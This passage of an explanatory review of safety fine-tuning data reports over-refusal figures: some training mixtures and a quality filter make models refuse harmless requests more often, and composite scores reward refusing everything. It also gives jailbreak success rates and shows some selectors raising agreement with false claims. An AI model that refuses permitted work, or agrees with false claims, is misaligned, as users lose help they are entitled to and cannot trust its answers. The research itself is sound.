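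The *FalseReject* team mixed 1,300 look-alikes with 12,000 general examples and fine-tuned five base models. They did this once with ordinary instructions from the Tulu 3 collection and once with OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning. For harmful prompts, they counted a response as safe if it was a refusal or a partial answer that left out anything dangerous. For harmless prompts, they counted full and partial answers as successes. These are averages for the two largest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

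| Training data | Harmful prompts handled safely (%) | OR-Bench answered (%) | FalseReject test answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 98.0 | 48.9 | 61.5 |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 98.7 | 71.1 | 99.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 30.9 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 99.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

With Tulu 3, which already contains safety data, the look-alikes mainly reduced over-refusal. OR-Bench gives a better estimate of the size of this effect because its prompts come from another project, although the team also took ideas from OR-Bench for its own prompts.

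The OpenThoughts result is more surprising, since adding harmless prompts raised the share of harmful prompts the model handled safely from 31% to 99%. This is probably because the answers to the added prompts spell out what would be dangerous and avoid it. In LIS, by contrast, training only on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones produced a much less safe model than training on a mixture that included harmful prompts.

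The scoring also favors careful partial answers. It counts a partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that gave one to every prompt would score 100% in every column. FalseReject's four-part answers teach models to do something close to this. A user who asks how to kill weeds may get an answer and still be annoyed by the warnings around it.

Training on harmless prompts that look harmful did not make these models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Tulu 3, the success rates of four automated attacks fell by 2.5 to 6 percentage points when FalseReject was added, but remained high, at 27.5% to 84.5%.

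### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics, programming and other tasks, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared three ways of training on prompts from SafeChain:

- In the original SafeChain method, the model imitates answers by a larger model.
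- In ThinkSafe, the model imitates its own answers. For harmful prompts, it writes these under an instruction to refuse, and Llama Guard removes the unsafe ones.
- In OPSA, the researchers' own method, the model learns to match a frozen copy of itself that sees an instruction to refuse harmful requests or help with harmless ones, much as PolicyAlign uses a copy that sees the safety policy.

The researchers tested five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The averages are:

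| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Mathematics, science and programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

The safety tax was 4.5 points for SafeChain, 3.5 for ThinkSafe and 0.4 for OPSA. All three used prompts from the same source, so the tax must depend heavily on who writes the answers and how the model learns from them. Fu and colleagues argue that imitation spreads its effect over every token of an answer, while whether the model refuses depends mostly on the first few. OPSA changes the model mainly where the frozen copy's predictions differ from its own.

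Scores fell most in small models. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 12.7 points but didn't lower the 8-billion-parameter model's. STAR-1, with only 1,000 examples, lowered its models' scores by about one point on average. Using a small dataset doesn't prevent the loss entirely, though. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, its average over four general tests fell by 1.2 points with LIS and 1.8 with TRIDENT-Edge.

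### The ratio of harmless to harmful prompts

Fu and colleagues also varied the mixture, using between 8 and 128 harmful prompts and adding one, two, five or ten times as many harmless ones. They trained two small models on each of the 24 mixtures with both OPSA and ThinkSafe. OPSA did better in 46 of the 48 comparisons, so its advantage does not depend on a particular ratio.

The experiment is less useful for choosing a ratio, because the paper reports each result only as a composite score:

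S = 1 − (sum of three harmful-answer rates and two refusal rates) / 5

Harmful answers count for three-fifths of this score and needless refusals for two-fifths, so a model can improve its score by refusing more requests of every kind. One variant of OPSA reduced harmful answers by 3.6 points and increased needless refusals by 3.8, and its score still rose by 0.6.

A separate set of runs suggests that the composite can stay nearly constant while needless refusals vary widely. The researchers kept 96 harmful prompts and varied the number of harmless ones from 96 to 960. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the strongest instruction, the composite averaged 88.4%, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. The refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts averaged 19.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. Some mixtures must have caused far more needless refusals than others, but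 these averages don't show which ones. A curator who tests mixtures should therefore keep the two rates separate.

### How filters change behavior

A filter can cause over-refusal even when the pool contains many harmless prompts, if it tends to select the wrong answers. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, tested this with about 300,000 examples of conversation, mathematics, programming and safety. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on subsets chosen at random, by the model's error on each example, by a quality score, or for diversity. The selectors scored examples during training. Every subset had the same number of tokens, so selecting longer answers could not increase the amount of training.

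A selector can change the mix of answers for the same reason that a filter can change the mix of risk categories. If the pool has N examples, each has a weight of 1/N. A selector gives the rejected examples a weight of 0 and the others a larger weight, w. For any property a, such as whether an answer is a refusal,

average of a after selection = average of a in the pool + Σ (w − 1/N) × a

where the sum runs over the whole pool. Suppose two of ten examples are refusals, and a selector keeps five examples, including both refusals. Each refusal's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the share of refusals is 0.2 + 2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.4, twice what it was. The sum is zero only if the weights are uncorrelated with the property. A quality score that slightly favors refusals therefore teaches the model to refuse more, even if nobody included refusal in the definition of quality.

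These are the results when each subset contained 10% of the pool's tokens:

| Selection | Task score | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Average answer (tokens) | Agreement with false claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 24.7 |
| High error | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 28.5 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 25.4 |

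Quality selection gave the best task score, but it increased needless refusals by half and made answers 12% longer. The subset it selected had 1.68 times the pool's share of long answers and 1.47 times the pool's share of refusal wording. Diversity selection left these shares almost unchanged, at 1.07 and 1.03 times the pool's. It changed the model's behavior much less, but it also improved the task score less.

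Zeng and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the selected data predicts the direction of the change. The high-error selector is a partial exception. It increased the share of refusal wording in the selected data by 25%, yet the model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Perhaps many of the extra refusals were responses to ambiguous or harmless prompts. A curator should count refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately, because a single count of refusal phrases combines the two.

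The changes were largest when the selector kept only 1% of the pool and roughly half as large when it kept 25%. Safety curators often keep a very small share of their pool, as Wang and colleagues did for STAR-1, so they have particular reason to check for such side effects.

### Balancing style and refusals

Zeng and colleagues propose a remedy called alignment-aware selection. It labels each example for length, format, refusal, expressions of uncertainty, agreement with the user and topic. It then selects examples by their quality scores, plus a bonus for coverage and minus a penalty:

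penalty = ρ × (squared distance between the label averages of the subset and the pool)

The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty. If long answers make up 25% of the pool but 40% of the subset so far, the next long answer's score goes down and the next short answer's score goes up.

Applying the remedy to the quality-selected data lowered the task score by only 0.2 points, to 71.4. Needless refusals fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, and the average answer shortened from 207 tokens to 190. Balancing topics alone removed only about an eighth of the change in length, while balancing style alone removed nearly two-thirds. A safety set with perfectly balanced risk categories could therefore still teach a model to write overly long answers.

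The larger loss was in safety, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 85.1% to 81.9%, close to the 81.2% for random selection. Because the penalty uses the pool as its target, it removes welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. A safety curator could instead set a target with more refusals of harmful prompts and fewer of harmless ones, but the experiments did not test this.

The evidence comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions, and automated judges measured most of the behaviors. The selectors ranked in the same order by overall change whether the judge was rule-based, a language model or a combination of the two. The size of the overall change is harder to interpret, because the paper's definition implies that quality selection, which scored 0.36, moved no behavior by more than 0.36 standard deviations across random training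 runs. The rise in needless refusals would fit that limit only if the refusal rate varied by about 13 points from run to run, which is implausible.

The pool also mixed safety examples with many other kinds. If every example in a pool were a refusal, a quality filter could not raise the share of refusals, though it could still favor the longest or most apologetic ones.
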